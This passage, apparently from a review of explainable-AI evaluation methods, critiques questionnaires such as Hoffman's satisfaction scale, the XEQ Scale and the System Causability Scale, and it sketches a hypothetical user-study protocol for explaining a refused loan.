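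The approach defines interactivity more strictly than the survey does. In the survey, trying out a different income on the bank's web page counts as interactivity. Neither that nor correcting a wrongly recorded missed payment changes the model. But if a loan officer sees that years in the current job raise the estimate, and tells the system to ignore this for parents returning to work, the model changes, and so do the estimates for many future applicants. A researcher can then test whether the model has improved, which is a firmer result than a rating of how interactive the system felt.

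Explanatory debugging also anticipates half of accessibility, since the survey's definition includes letting end users help to improve a model.

### Attributes with other origins

The other four attributes come mainly from outside HCI. Causality and transferability were already among Lipton's desiderata for machine learning. Confidence, which the survey uses to mean that a model is stable and reliable, is a concern of statistics and machine learning. Fairness draws heavily on law and ethics, although HCI researchers also study how fair people find decisions, as Binns and colleagues did.

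The HCI questionnaires have little on these four attributes because they rely on what users can report. Users can say whether an explanation was clear, but someone who has seen a single refusal can't say whether the model would give the same estimate after retraining, or whether a pay rise would really make people more likely to repay.

### The Goodness Checklist and the Explanation Satisfaction Scale

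Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, brought research on automation into XAI. They expect good and satisfying explanations to improve users' mental model, or understanding, of the system, which should then lead to appropriate trust and better performance. They treat this chain as a hypothesis and propose separate measures for each stage so that other researchers can test it.

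They took seven attributes of explanations from the psychological literature, including Muir's papers and a study of cruise control by Cahour and Forzy. The attributes are understandability, feeling of satisfaction, sufficiency of detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. Only trustworthiness is also among the survey's eight, though sufficiency of detail and usefulness both relate to informativeness.

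Hoffman and colleagues used these attributes in two instruments. Researchers or domain experts who didn't build the system fill in the Goodness Checklist, without reference to any particular user. Users fill in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale after working with the system. Hoffman and colleagues define "satisfaction" as how well users feel they understand the system. The table shortens the wording slightly.

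| Subject | Goodness Checklist (yes or no) | Satisfaction Scale (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Helps me understand how the tool works | From the explanation, I understand how the tool works |
| Satisfaction | Is satisfying | Is satisfying |
| Detail | Is sufficiently detailed | Has sufficient detail |
| Completeness | Is sufficiently complete | Seems complete |
| Use | Helps me know how to use the tool | Tells me how to use the tool |
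| Goals | (no item) | Is useful to my goals |
| Accuracy | Lets me know how accurate or reliable the tool is | Shows me how accurate the tool is |
| Trust | Lets me know how trustworthy the tool is | Lets me judge when to trust and not trust the tool |

The scale's items and the attributes both number eight only by coincidence. No item on the scale covers causality, fairness, transferability, or whether the user can question or adjust anything. The last item comes close to calibration but records only the user's opinion, so a loan officer can strongly agree with it and still trust the model in the wrong cases.

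The checklist is meant to judge the explanation and not its effect on a user, yet several items contain the word "me", so experts have to answer partly for themselves. A more serious problem is that no item covers whether the explanation is true. An expert could answer yes to all seven items for the statement that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, without ever entering that income into the bank's model. Yet Hoffman (2019), in slides from a talk, puts "veridicality or fidelity" first among the criteria for good explanations in the literature, and XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a web page that offers the checklist to researchers, includes accuracy in its description of a good explanation. XAITK also notes that data on the checklist's reliability would be valuable. A simple way to start would be to have two experts judge the same explanations separately.

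Hoffman and colleagues recommend a separate trust scale, again with eight items. One of them is "I can count on it to be correct all the time." If the bank's model is right about 80 applicants in 100, a well-informed loan officer should strongly disagree, and will get a lower trust score for it. Hoffman and colleagues want users to know when to mistrust a system, but the total on this scale simply rises with trust. To measure calibration, researchers would have to compare the answers with the model's actual record. Many studies could usefully adopt the paper's recommendation to measure trust repeatedly, because trust changes with experience.

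### How Hoffman and colleagues tested the satisfaction scale

Hoffman and colleagues gave the scale's nine original items to 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers sponsored by DARPA, an American military research agency. Each person marked every item as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The researchers used the answers to calculate a content validity ratio for each item, which runs from −1 if everybody rejects the item to +1 if everybody accepts it. For example, an item that 25 of the 35 accept scores (25 − 17.5) / 17.5 = 0.43.

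The average ratio was 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among people with doctorates, below the critical value of 0.50 that the paper cites. Hoffman and colleagues still considered this reasonably high agreement. The paper also counts "useful" answers as acceptance, although the method normally counts only "essential" ones. Many raters found an item about irrelevant details confusing, so the researchers dropped it and kept the other eight.

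The researchers then tested whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at an institute where Hoffman worked, rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane prediction and phone directions. Experts had written the good explanations, and the researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some mistakes. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large, but its p-value was just under 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05.

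The published figures also contain errors. Eight items with a maximum of 5 can't add up to more than 40, so an average of 42.75 is impossible. The volunteers may have used the nine-item version. The paper gives the test statistic as F = .455, which would mean a p-value of about 0.5. An F of 4.55 would fit, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

Most experts found the scale's items relevant, and a few readers gave higher marks to better explanations, but this evidence does not fully support Hoffman and colleagues' conclusion that the scale is valid. None of the explanations the readers rated was about an individual decision by a machine-learning model. Researchers have still used the scale widely, and a journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), gives enough detail for others to use it.

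### Cronbach's alpha

Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, give the formula for Cronbach's alpha, the index of agreement among a questionnaire's items. For a scale with M items, it is:

α = M / (M − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals)

Suppose four refused applicants rate the bank's explanation on three items. The variance in the bottom row is the average squared distance of a column's values from their mean.

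| Applicant | I understand | Satisfying | Complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 14.5 |

The item variances sum to 5.5, so α = 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5) = 0.93. Researchers usually regard 0.7 or more as good. The totals vary so much because the same people give high or low ratings on all three items. If the answers to the three items had been unrelated, the variance of the totals would have been about 5.5 and alpha about 0.

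Now suppose the bank had falsely told all four applicants that it refused them because of their postcodes, which its model doesn't use. Suppose also that the applicants then try to predict ten of the model's decisions, and A gets three right, B four, C six and D eight. The people who reported the best understanding have the worst, but alpha is still 0.93, because it is calculated only from the ratings. The scale consistently measures something, perhaps how plausible the explanation sounded, but not understanding.

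A researcher can also raise alpha by repeating a question. If the bank adds "I see how the model works" and everyone answers it exactly as they answered the first item, alpha rises to 0.97, although the new item adds no information.

Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for the satisfaction scale. It seems to describe the consistency of the experts' judgments about which items were essential, not users' answers, because it is reported with those judgments, before anyone rates an explanation. It also doesn't fit the paper's average correlation between items of 0.71, which for eight items would normally produce an alpha of about 0.95.

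Researchers have to compare a consistent scale with something other than more ratings to find out whether it measures the right thing. *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023) does this for another XAI questionnaire by comparing the answers with a set of quantitative metrics. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) tests users' performance as well as their satisfaction, which is sensible because people sometimes rate empty explanations highly.

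### The XEQ Scale

An applicant who is refused a loan may ask the bank why it refused, how it calculated the score and what similar people did to get credit. Wijekoon and colleagues call the whole exchange an XAI experience, and their XEQ (XAI Experience Quality) Scale rates that exchange rather than a single explanation.

The team started with 33 items from existing instruments: seven from the Goodness Checklist, eight each from Hoffman's satisfaction and trust scales, and ten from the System Causability Scale. The last of these adapts a general usability questionnaire to explanations and, despite its name, isn't about cause and effect among a model's variables. The team wrote seven more items about interaction, which the older scales barely covered. After removing duplicates and merging similar items, it had 32.

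Thirteen XAI experts then studied three examples: a chatbot that recommends university courses, a tool that looks for fractures in X-rays and a system that assesses welfare applications. They rated each item's relevance and clarity. An item's score was the share of experts who rated it somewhat or extremely relevant. The usual minimum is 0.78, which here means 11 of the 13 experts. Wijekoon and colleagues relaxed it slightly to keep four items that only ten experts supported, including "The experience was satisfying", which left 18 items in total. Only four of these had the support of all 13 experts. The average score was 0.88, slightly below the paper's target of 0.90.

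The team assigned the 18 items to four dimensions. Learning (four items) covers gaining knowledge or competence, utility (six) covers completing a task, fulfilment (five) covers achieving the goals of XAI, and engagement (three) covers the quality of the interaction.

Two items about interactivity, "I could adjust the level of detail on demand" and "I was able to express all my explanation needs", were in the list of 32 but are not in the final scale. The three engagement items are about whether the explanations were consistent, whether they arrived in good time and whether the experience progressed sensibly. A well-made video could satisfy all three, and the team showed participants in the pilot study videos of the systems. A high engagement score therefore doesn't show that users could question or adjust anything. The final scale also omits the only item about fairness.

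The earlier list contained the item "The experience showed me how accurate the system is". The final scale has an apparent rewording of it, about whether the information "showed me that the AI system performs well". This change creates a different problem, because an explanation that makes it clear the bank's model is poor would score well on the earlier item but badly on the final one.

In the pilot, 238 people rated either a good or a deliberately bad version of the course chatbot or the welfare system. The bad versions' explanations varied less, matched users' questions and knowledge less well and did little to encourage engagement. The good versions averaged 71 out of 90 and the bad ones 58. Alpha was 0.956, partly because the scale is long. An eight-item scale whose answers agreed equally well would reach only about 0.91. When 35 participants rated the chatbot again four weeks later,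 their two sets of scores correlated at 0.76, so the ratings were fairly stable.

The scale clearly separates the good versions from the bad ones on average, but less well for individuals. A simple classifier that used a person's 18 answers to guess which version they had seen was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random. The paper reports a very large effect size of 1.76, meaning that the two averages differ by 1.76 times the typical spread of scores within a group. The p-value from its own t-test implies an effect size of about 0.8, which fits the classifier's modest accuracy better.

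(Both papers call this kind of check "discriminant validity". In psychology, the term more often means that a scale is distinct from scales for other qualities, which neither of them tested.)

The evidence for the four dimensions is also weak. The team's factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers vary together, found one dominant factor behind all 18 items. Wijekoon and colleagues support the four dimensions by noting that every item was strongly related to its own dimension, but this would be true of almost any grouping if the items mostly reflect one general opinion. In the paper's example, a manager at an insurance company sees a low utility score from the sales staff and adds an explanation to help them with their task. That diagnosis works only if the score can be low for reasons specific to utility, which the pilot doesn't establish. Until someone does, the total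 score is safer to use than the separate dimensions.

### Satisfaction items under another name

Studies do not always credit borrowed questionnaire items to their original source. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had 15 people play a loan-approval game with no explanation, a basic one, a more detailed one or an interactive one, then fill in one questionnaire on trust and another on explainability. Sunny correctly credits the trust questionnaire in the appendix to Hoffman. The paper attributes the explainability questionnaire to "COP-12", a framework by Nauta and colleagues, and describes it as covering correctness, completeness, coherence and contextual utility.

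The seven explainability items in the appendix are the first seven items of Hoffman's Explanation Satisfaction Scale, in the same order and almost word for word. The first item uses "know" instead of "understand". The appendix omits only the scale's item about when to trust the tool.

The wrong credit changes what the results appear to mean. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, who reviewed definitions of such properties, describe correctness as whether an explanation identifies the causes that the model actually used. None of the seven items measures that, and users couldn't judge it by reading an explanation. The average explainability rating in the study rose from 2.81 with no explanation to 4.15 with the interactive one. But people who received no explanation had none to rate as satisfying or complete, so it is hard to say what their 2.81 refers to. The trust ratings rose nearly as much, from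 2.98 to 4.22, which could mean that both questionnaires measured the same general impression of the game.

The paper also describes the response scale as five-point in one place and seven-point in another. A rating of 4.15 is high on a five-point scale but barely above the middle on a seven-point one. The results table is labelled 1 to 5, which is probably right. Even so, the paper's description of the questionnaire would lead readers to take these averages as evidence that the interactive explanations were more correct, when they show at most that 15 people found them more satisfying.

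## How the goals are turned into questions and tasks in user studies

Many papers that name a goal such as trustworthiness never turn it into a question or a task for users. In *Beyond one-shot explanations*, Mindlin, Beer and colleagues (2025) reviewed systems that explain a model through dialogue and let the user ask follow-up questions. They started with 1,339 records and kept 15 papers (14 in an earlier version of the review). They recorded which of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' nine goals each paper mentioned.

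### Goals and evaluations in dialogue systems

Interactivity came up in 14 of the 15 papers and trustworthiness in nine. No paper mentioned transferability, accessibility or privacy awareness. This ranking is very different from the one in the 2019 survey, where informativeness came first and interactivity was near the bottom.

Some difference is to be expected because dialogue systems are interactive by design, but the counting method exaggerates it. Mindlin and colleagues searched the papers for keywords. They counted "interaction" towards interactivity, and almost any paper on dialogue contains that word. For informativeness, they searched for phrases such as "internal working" and "internal reasoning", so a paper about giving loan applicants useful advice would have counted only if it used one of these phrases.

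The review doesn't count how many systems were tested against the goals mentioned for them, but its description of the evaluations allows a rough estimate. Six of the 15 papers report results from users. Nine papers mention trust, but the review describes a trust result from only one. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler found that a dialogue about hotel recommendations increased perceived trust. The results on interactivity mostly show what people did with a dialogue. Kuźba and Biecek analysed 621 conversations to see which questions people ask about a model. In a study of a planning tool by Valmeekam and colleagues, 32 of 35 participants asked for explanations. These results show that people will use an interactive system, but they aren't evidence that interacting helped them.

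Only Sklar and Azhar tested explanations objectively, by measuring users' performance on a task. Their participants played a treasure-hunt game with a robot that could answer "why" questions. The results were the least encouraging in the review. The answers didn't significantly improve performance, and fewer than a third of the participants felt any need to ask.

### Asking people to rate explanations on the goals

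A researcher could also define each goal for participants and have them rate explanations on it directly. Few studies do this, and none seems to cover all eight. The closest studies cover one or two, often using their own definitions.

Malandri and colleagues had 45 people assess explanations on six qualities, including causality and ease of understanding. The explanations came from SHAP and LIME, another feature-attribution method. According to *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025), 15 participants had a technical background, 15 did not, and 15 were managers. Participants preferred explanations in words to charts. A participant who gave a high mark for causality might have meant that the explanation showed what drove the model, or what causes the outcome in the world.

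*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) reports a pilot with three groups and, judging from its test statistics, 58 participants. They rated how understandable the explanations were, how trustworthy the decision maker was, procedural fairness (how the decision was made) and informational fairness (how well it was explained). The groups differed significantly on both kinds of fairness. But ratings of procedural fairness correlated at 0.78 with ratings of trustworthiness, so the two share about 60% of their variation. Procedural fairness correlated with understandability at only 0.23, so participants did distinguish between some qualities. People who knew more about AI gave higher ratings for fairness and trustworthiness, so the choice of participants could raise a score without any change to the explanation.

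The largest of these studies concerns accessibility. In *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning*, Chao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explained house-price predictions to non-experts with a SHAP chart and with a short story that a language model wrote from the SHAP results. They collected 379 valid questionnaires. Each respondent saw both formats and rated their accessibility from 1 to 5. The stories averaged 3.86 and the charts 3.71 for questions about why the model hadn't given a different price, and 3.87 and 3.71 for questions about what would happen if an input changed. Both differences are statistically significant but small, at less than a fifth of the typical spread of answers.

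The same questionnaire shows that ratings can mislead when people can't observe what they are rating. Respondents rated how well each format avoided exposing the model's internal details. The stories scored worse than the charts, significantly so for the "why not" questions, although Chao and colleagues had deliberately kept such details out of the stories. The researchers suspect that the stories looked more detailed. Someone asked to rate a model's stability after reading about one refused loan can't observe it either.

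Teaching participants what a word means might help them use it to rate explanations. Lay participants in the survey in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) learned 12 criteria, including interactivity and stability, through short exercises. Each participant read a definition, chose which of two explanations met it better, and saw the right answer with the relevant part highlighted. The survey covered how much the criteria matter in different situations, so it didn't produce scores for explanations, but other researchers could use the same training before a rating study.

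Training raters doesn't guarantee that they will agree. Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, had 20 people compare answers from a fixed template with answers from a language model in dialogues about loans and diabetes. Participants received guidelines, sample ratings and all the information they needed to check the facts. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. On usefulness, it was 0.56 for experts and 0.42 for lay people. On factual correctness, it was 0.02 and 0.04, even though the calculation used only the three most consistent raters in each group. (Alpha can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same high rating, so the raters may have disagreed less than these values suggest.) Experts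 considered the language model's answers less accurate than the template's, but lay people rated them higher on accuracy and every other quality measured, so results from lay people alone would have favored the language model throughout.

### A protocol for the refused loan

The following protocol illustrates how a single study could rate and test all eight attributes. Nobody has run it or validated its questions. Its basic design resembles that of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), which compared several types of explanation, including feature importance and counterfactuals, with no explanation. The study collected objective and subjective measures from 286 participants.

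The researcher first simulates a population of borrowers, to know who would repay and why, and trains a lending model on them. Then 300 lay participants each read the same 12 applications, along with the model's estimates and decisions. A random 100 also see a feature attribution for each application, another 100 see a counterfactual, and the remaining 100 see no explanation. Everyone rates eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and attempts eight tasks. Participants who were given explanations can consult them during tasks about a particular applicant but not during tasks about the model in general.

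| Attribute | Statement to rate | Task | Error that would make them disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | I feel safe relying on the model | Decide on 20 applications with the model's advice, which is wrong for five | A convincing explanation leads people to accept wrong advice |
| Causality | I understand what makes people repay | Say whether a pay rise would change an applicant's estimate, and whether it would change the chance of repayment | People assume that whatever moves the estimate also affects repayment |
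| Transferability | I can tell where the model wouldn't work | Choose which of four new groups of applicants the model will judge worst | People assume that reasons which make sense for salaried applicants hold for everyone |
| Informativeness | I know enough to advise this applicant | Choose the applicant's best next step from four | The details are interesting but have no bearing on the choice |
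| Confidence (the model's stability) | The model would decide the same way if the bank retrained it | Pick out the applicants whose results change after retraining | People take a precise figure to be a stable one |
| Fairness | The way the model decided was fair | Say whether the model puts people who took time out to raise children at a disadvantage | People notice the disadvantage and approve of it, or miss it and assume there is none |
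| Accessibility | The decision was easy to understand | Find mistakes in the bank's records, which the bank corrects before retraining the model | A simple explanation leaves out the input that contains the mistake |
| Interactivity | I could question the model about its decision | Find out what the model would decide if the applicant paid off the debt | People who have read a what-if statement feel as if they had asked for it |

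None of the statements mentions an explanation, because the group that doesn't get one must be able to answer them too. The statement on trustworthiness is adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale, which *Features of Explainability* (2022) reprints in full. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) points out that tone alone can affect how much people trust an explanation, so the researcher should write both types of explanation in the same neutral tone.

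The interactivity row is a check on the other ratings. Nobody in the three groups can question the model, so everyone should disagree with the statement. If the counterfactual group agrees more than the others, its members are probably rating how much they liked the explanation, which makes their other ratings suspect. A proper test of interactivity would need a fourth group that could enter new values and see the result, and the researcher could record how participants used this feature. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) lists measures of this kind, such as whether people open an explanation and how long they spend on it, but spending a long time could mean either interest or confusion.

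Some of the errors listed in the last column have occurred in experiments. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes user studies in which explanations made of rules or examples often increased people's reliance on predictions, even wrong ones. In a master's thesis, Papenmeier found that people reported the most trust in an accurate system without explanations, yet were more willing to follow an accurate system when it gave meaningful explanations. Relying on the questionnaire alone would have led to a recommendation against explanations, although people's behaviour supported including them.

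A study that tests all eight attributes at once makes 48 comparisons, because each attribute has a rating and a task, and there are three pairs of groups to compare. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three would look significant even if the explanations had no effect, so the researcher should state in advance which comparisons matter. *OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) provides software for such studies and a checklist for documenting them, whose first item is whether the researchers registered their plans beforehand. The groups may also be too small. With 100 people in each, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and would usually miss one as small as the difference in accessibility that Chao and colleagues found.

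Causality, fairness and accessibility have the fewest direct tests of the eight, so they need the most work before anyone could run this protocol.

### Causality and the System Causability Scale

The best-known questionnaire named for causes is the System Causability Scale. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) uses "causability" for how well an explanation gives a particular user causal understanding in a particular setting, and adapts the scale from the System Usability Scale of 1986. Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5, and the researcher divides the total by 50. In the paper's example, a doctor rated a well-known tool that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease from inputs such as age, cholesterol and smoking. The table shortens the statements slightly.

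| Statement | Subject | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The data included all relevant known causal factors | Causes | 3 |
| I understood the explanations within the context of my work | Understanding | 5 |
| I could change the level of detail on demand | Control | 5 |
| I did not need support to understand the explanations | Ease | 5 |
| The explanations helped me to understand causality | Causes | 5 |
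| I was able to use the explanations with my knowledge base | Use | 3 |
| I did not find inconsistencies between explanations | Consistency | 5 |
| Most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly | Ease | 3 |
| I did not need more references in the explanations | Completeness | 4 |
| I received the explanations in a timely and efficient manner | Speed | 5 |

The ratings add up to 43, for a score of 0.86. Only two of the ten statements mention causes, and one of these is about the data, not the explanation. Someone who strongly disagreed with those two and strongly agreed with the other eight would still give a score of 0.84. The scale is mainly a usability questionnaire, so readers can learn very little about causality from a high score.

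Another weakness of the statement about understanding causality is that nobody checks the answer. The doctor gave it 5, but that understanding may have come from medical school, where doctors learn that smoking damages the heart. Holzinger and colleagues note that most machine-learning models rely on correlation. They argue that measuring causability requires either a causal model or a defined mapping between the machine's model and a human one, but researchers can fill in the scale without either.

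The scores are also easy to misread. A person who strongly agrees with every statement gives a perfect score on the causability scale, where all the statements are favourable, but only 50 out of 100 on the usability scale, which mixes positive and negative statements. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as an average causability score. This figure appears to come from the usability scale, on which 68 is about average, but the two scales convert ratings differently, and the lowest possible causability score is 0.20, not zero. A usability score of 68 corresponds to an average rating of 3.72 out of 5, which would be 0.74 on the causability scale.

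Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated the scale into Italian and had 15 experts judge whether each statement was necessary. They dropped the statement about most people learning quickly and reworded three others, including both statements about causes. They report a content validity ratio of 0.55 for the statement about understanding causality, just above their minimum of 0.49. That ratio is impossible with 15 experts, because it would be 0.47 if 11 accepted the statement and 0.60 if 12 did. The statement that matters most for causality may therefore have failed the test. Another change altered the meaning of the statement about detail. The original asks users to rate whether they could change the level of detail on demand, while the Italian wording is closer to whether they could adjust it in response to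 requests they receive.

Researchers also disagree about what the scale should measure. *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (2024) lists two definitions of causability from earlier work. Under the first, an explanation has causability if it makes the causal links between the inputs and the model's predictions explicit. The second, Holzinger's, requires the user to reach a certain level of causal understanding. An explanation could make the links explicit and still leave the user without that understanding.

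Studies of causal explanations don't always ask participants about causes. *CausalXRL* (2026) explains the behaviour of game-playing agents with graphs of causes and effects. Participants rated the graphs for particular game states an average of 4.63 for helping them understand the agents, 4.50 for satisfaction and 4.38 for containing enough information. None of these ratings measured whether participants could tell a cause from a coincidence.

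The simulated borrowers in the loan protocol allow a direct test. The researcher can set up the simulation so that insecure work causes both low incomes and missed repayments, while income itself has no effect on repayment. The model has no data on job security, so it learns to use income instead. The feature attribution then correctly shows that income lowered the applicant's estimate, and the counterfactual correctly shows that £45,000 would have been enough. Participants learn that the applicant's employer has raised their pay to £45,000 on the same insecure contract. They then say whether the model's estimate will rise (it will) and whether the applicant has become more likely to repay (they haven't).

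The researcher should mark the two answers separately. The counterfactual reveals the answer about the estimate, so the group that sees it will probably do well on that question. But it may also encourage the wrong answer about repayment. Suppose 70% of the group without an explanation realised that the pay rise wouldn't affect repayment, but only 50% of the counterfactual group did, and the counterfactual group rated their own understanding higher. An evaluator who had only the ratings would recommend the counterfactual, even though it misled people about repayment.

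### Perceived fairness and detecting bias

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments in which people make decisions with AI, reports that studies of perceived fairness mostly use subjective measures, such as ratings. Only a few used a behavioural measure, such as whether people followed unfair recommendations.

Researchers can still learn something about detection from ratings if they vary how fair the model is. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) did this in *Explaining Models*, using data on criminal defendants from Florida. They trained a simple model to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, and a second version on data they had processed to reduce racial bias. Being African American raised the predicted risk in the original model (coefficient 0.177) but had almost no effect in the second (−0.036). The two versions were about equally accurate,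 at 67% and 68%.

The researchers used the same four styles of explanation as Binns and colleagues, but generated them from the model instead of writing them by hand. They randomly assigned 160 online workers to one version of the model and one style, with 20 people per combination. Each worker judged six defendants. For two of the six, the original model would have made a different prediction if the defendant had been of the other race. Workers made their own prediction, then saw the model's prediction with an explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made its prediction.

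On average, people rated the less biased model as fairer and gave lower ratings to the cases in which race made the difference. The gap between cases was widest for the counterfactual style, where people read an explicit statement that a defendant of the other race would have received a different prediction. But this style's advantage in exposing the original model's bias was statistically significant only when Dodge and colleagues accounted for whether each worker thought it was fair to use race at all. About a third thought it was fair or were neutral, and they didn't rate the biased model as less fair. The researchers tried several other analyses before this one, so it needs to be repeated with new participants.

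That third of the sample shows why a fairness rating is a poor measure of whether people detect bias. Someone can read that race changed the prediction, understand it and still rate the model 7 out of 7. The explanation has worked, because it revealed how the model treats people, but the rating records a moral opinion about that treatment. Some workers also gave low ratings because they distrusted any statistical judgment of individuals, whether or not they had spotted a bias.

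The experiment also makes counterfactuals look more useful for finding bias than they would be in practice. Race decided the outcome in only 23 of the original model's test cases, about 2%, all of them very close to the dividing line. Dodge and colleagues made such cases a third of what each worker saw. A judge reading explanations of ordinary cases would rarely come across one, and the other counterfactuals would give no hint that the model used race. The lending model has the same problem, because a counterfactual about income doesn't mention years in the current job, whereas the feature attribution always lists it.

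Even a list of every input may not be enough when the bias is indirect. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared models that used a protected feature, such as gender, with models that used a proxy (an apparently neutral feature that correlates with the protected one). Explanations helped people notice direct bias but not bias through a proxy. With both kinds of bias, explanations also tended to make people agree more with the model's biased decisions. Telling participants about the model's bias and the correlation behind it helped when the bias came through a proxy. For the bank, this would mean stating that parents returning to work tend to have fewer years in their current job, because most readers won't work that out from a table of contributions.

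Researchers can also measure how fair people's own decisions are after they have seen the model's advice. OpenHEXAI calculates this automatically and includes a German credit dataset with gender as the protected attribute. Suppose participants decide on credit applications from 20 women and 20 men, and ten in each group would repay. Among those who would repay, participants approve six women and nine men, a gap of 0.3 in approval rates, which is called the equal opportunity difference. Among those who wouldn't, they approve two women and four men, a gap of 0.2. The average of the two gaps, 0.25, is the average absolute odds difference. It would be zero if women and men had the same approval rate both among those who would repay and among those who wouldn't.

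These figures matter more to applicants than any rating because they describe who gets the money, but they don't show what participants noticed. A loan officer who ignores the model and judges everyone by the same standard could score zero without suspecting the model was biased. One who spots the bias and thinks it justified would score badly.

To measure whether participants detect a bias, the researcher has to ask a factual question and include a model without the bias. If 70% of participants with the biased lending model say that it puts returning parents at a disadvantage, but 60% of those with an unbiased model say the same, the explanation has helped only slightly, and most of the correct answers came from general suspicion. Asking separately whether the treatment is acceptable would keep participants' values out of the score.

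### Understanding a model and helping to improve it

Studies of accessibility usually measure whether non-experts understand a model, but not whether they can help improve it, which is the other half of the 2019 survey's definition. Chao and colleagues first describe accessibility as the extent to which non-technical audiences can "comprehend and engage with" AI decisions, but their questionnaire measures only how easily the user can understand the explanation. Their scores are reasonable evidence that people found the stories a little easier to read than the charts, but they do not show whether anyone could use a story to find a mistake in the model.

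Ease of understanding is simple to ask about, and questionnaires include it under various names. Two statements on the causability scale concern it. The Italian experts rejected the one about whether most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly. It is also an odd statement to put to an individual user, who knows only how quickly they learned themselves.

Evidence on taking part is much harder to find. Mindlin and colleagues define accessibility only as letting a model's users get involved in its development, and it is one of the goals that none of their 15 papers mentioned. The closest recent evidence comes from the 2025 study of concept explanations. A model of this type first identifies features that people have words for, such as the shape of a patch of skin, and bases its prediction on them. Users can correct a feature, and the model then makes a new prediction. Participants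 who made corrections gave lower ratings on several statements from the causability scale, including that they had understood the explanations and that most people would learn to understand them quickly.

Correcting the model may have shown people how little they had understood, or people who were already confused may have been more likely to intervene. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require randomly assigning who could make corrections. In either case, a study that measured accessibility only by ease of understanding would have rated the system least accessible for the most active participants. Each intervention also corrects a single prediction without changing the model, so it covers only part of what the survey means by improvement.

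A full test would measure the model before and after people had corrected its training data. In the loan protocol, the researcher could plant mistakes in the records of 200 past borrowers, such as a missed payment that never happened, and train the model on them. Participants mark anything that looks wrong in these records, and all but the group without explanations also see an explanation of the model's estimate for each borrower. The researcher then retrains the model on each group's corrections and compares the results on 1,000 new applications. Suppose the original model is right about 740 of them, the model retrained with corrections from the group without explanations is right about 750, and the one retrained with the attribution group's corrections is right about 790. The attributions have then helped people to improve the model. Counting corrections wouldn't be enough, since people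 can also change records that were right.

Real loan applicants would know their own finances better than any participant in an experiment, so they would be well placed to spot a false entry. But they would also want the loan, and an explanation that shows how much each missed payment counted against them would show them which entries to dispute, even accurate ones. A bank that invited corrections would have to check them against payment records before retraining its model. Otherwise, the model might predict repayment worse than before, even if applicants found it very accessible.

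## Testing trustworthiness and informativeness with explanations that say nothing

Suppose the bank adds one sentence to every refusal: "We refused this application because the model's assessment did not support a loan." The sentence has the form of a reason, but the applicant learns nothing from it. Researchers call this a placebic explanation, after the placebo in a drug trial. If people who read it trust the model more than people who see only the decision, the extra trust must come from being given an explanation at all, because the sentence gives them no information.

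A study with a placebic group can separate the effect of receiving any explanation from the effect of what the explanation contains. In a made-up example, average trust on a seven-point scale is 4.0 with no explanation, 4.7 with the placebic sentence and 4.9 with a feature attribution. Without the placebic group, the researcher would credit the attribution with the whole rise of 0.9, though 0.7 of it comes from receiving any explanation and only 0.2 from what the attribution contains.

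Whether an explanation is placebic depends on what its reader already knows. Someone who did not know that the bank used a model would learn something from the sentence above. Researchers therefore have to write placebic explanations using only facts that participants already know.

### The photocopier experiment

The idea comes from a social psychology experiment described in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier in New York and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, others an empty reason ("because I have to make copies"), and others a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The empty reason should work no better than no reason if people listened to the content, but as well as the real one if they granted favours out of habit whenever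 a request came with a reason.

| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person. For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For large favours, it worked no better than giving no reason.

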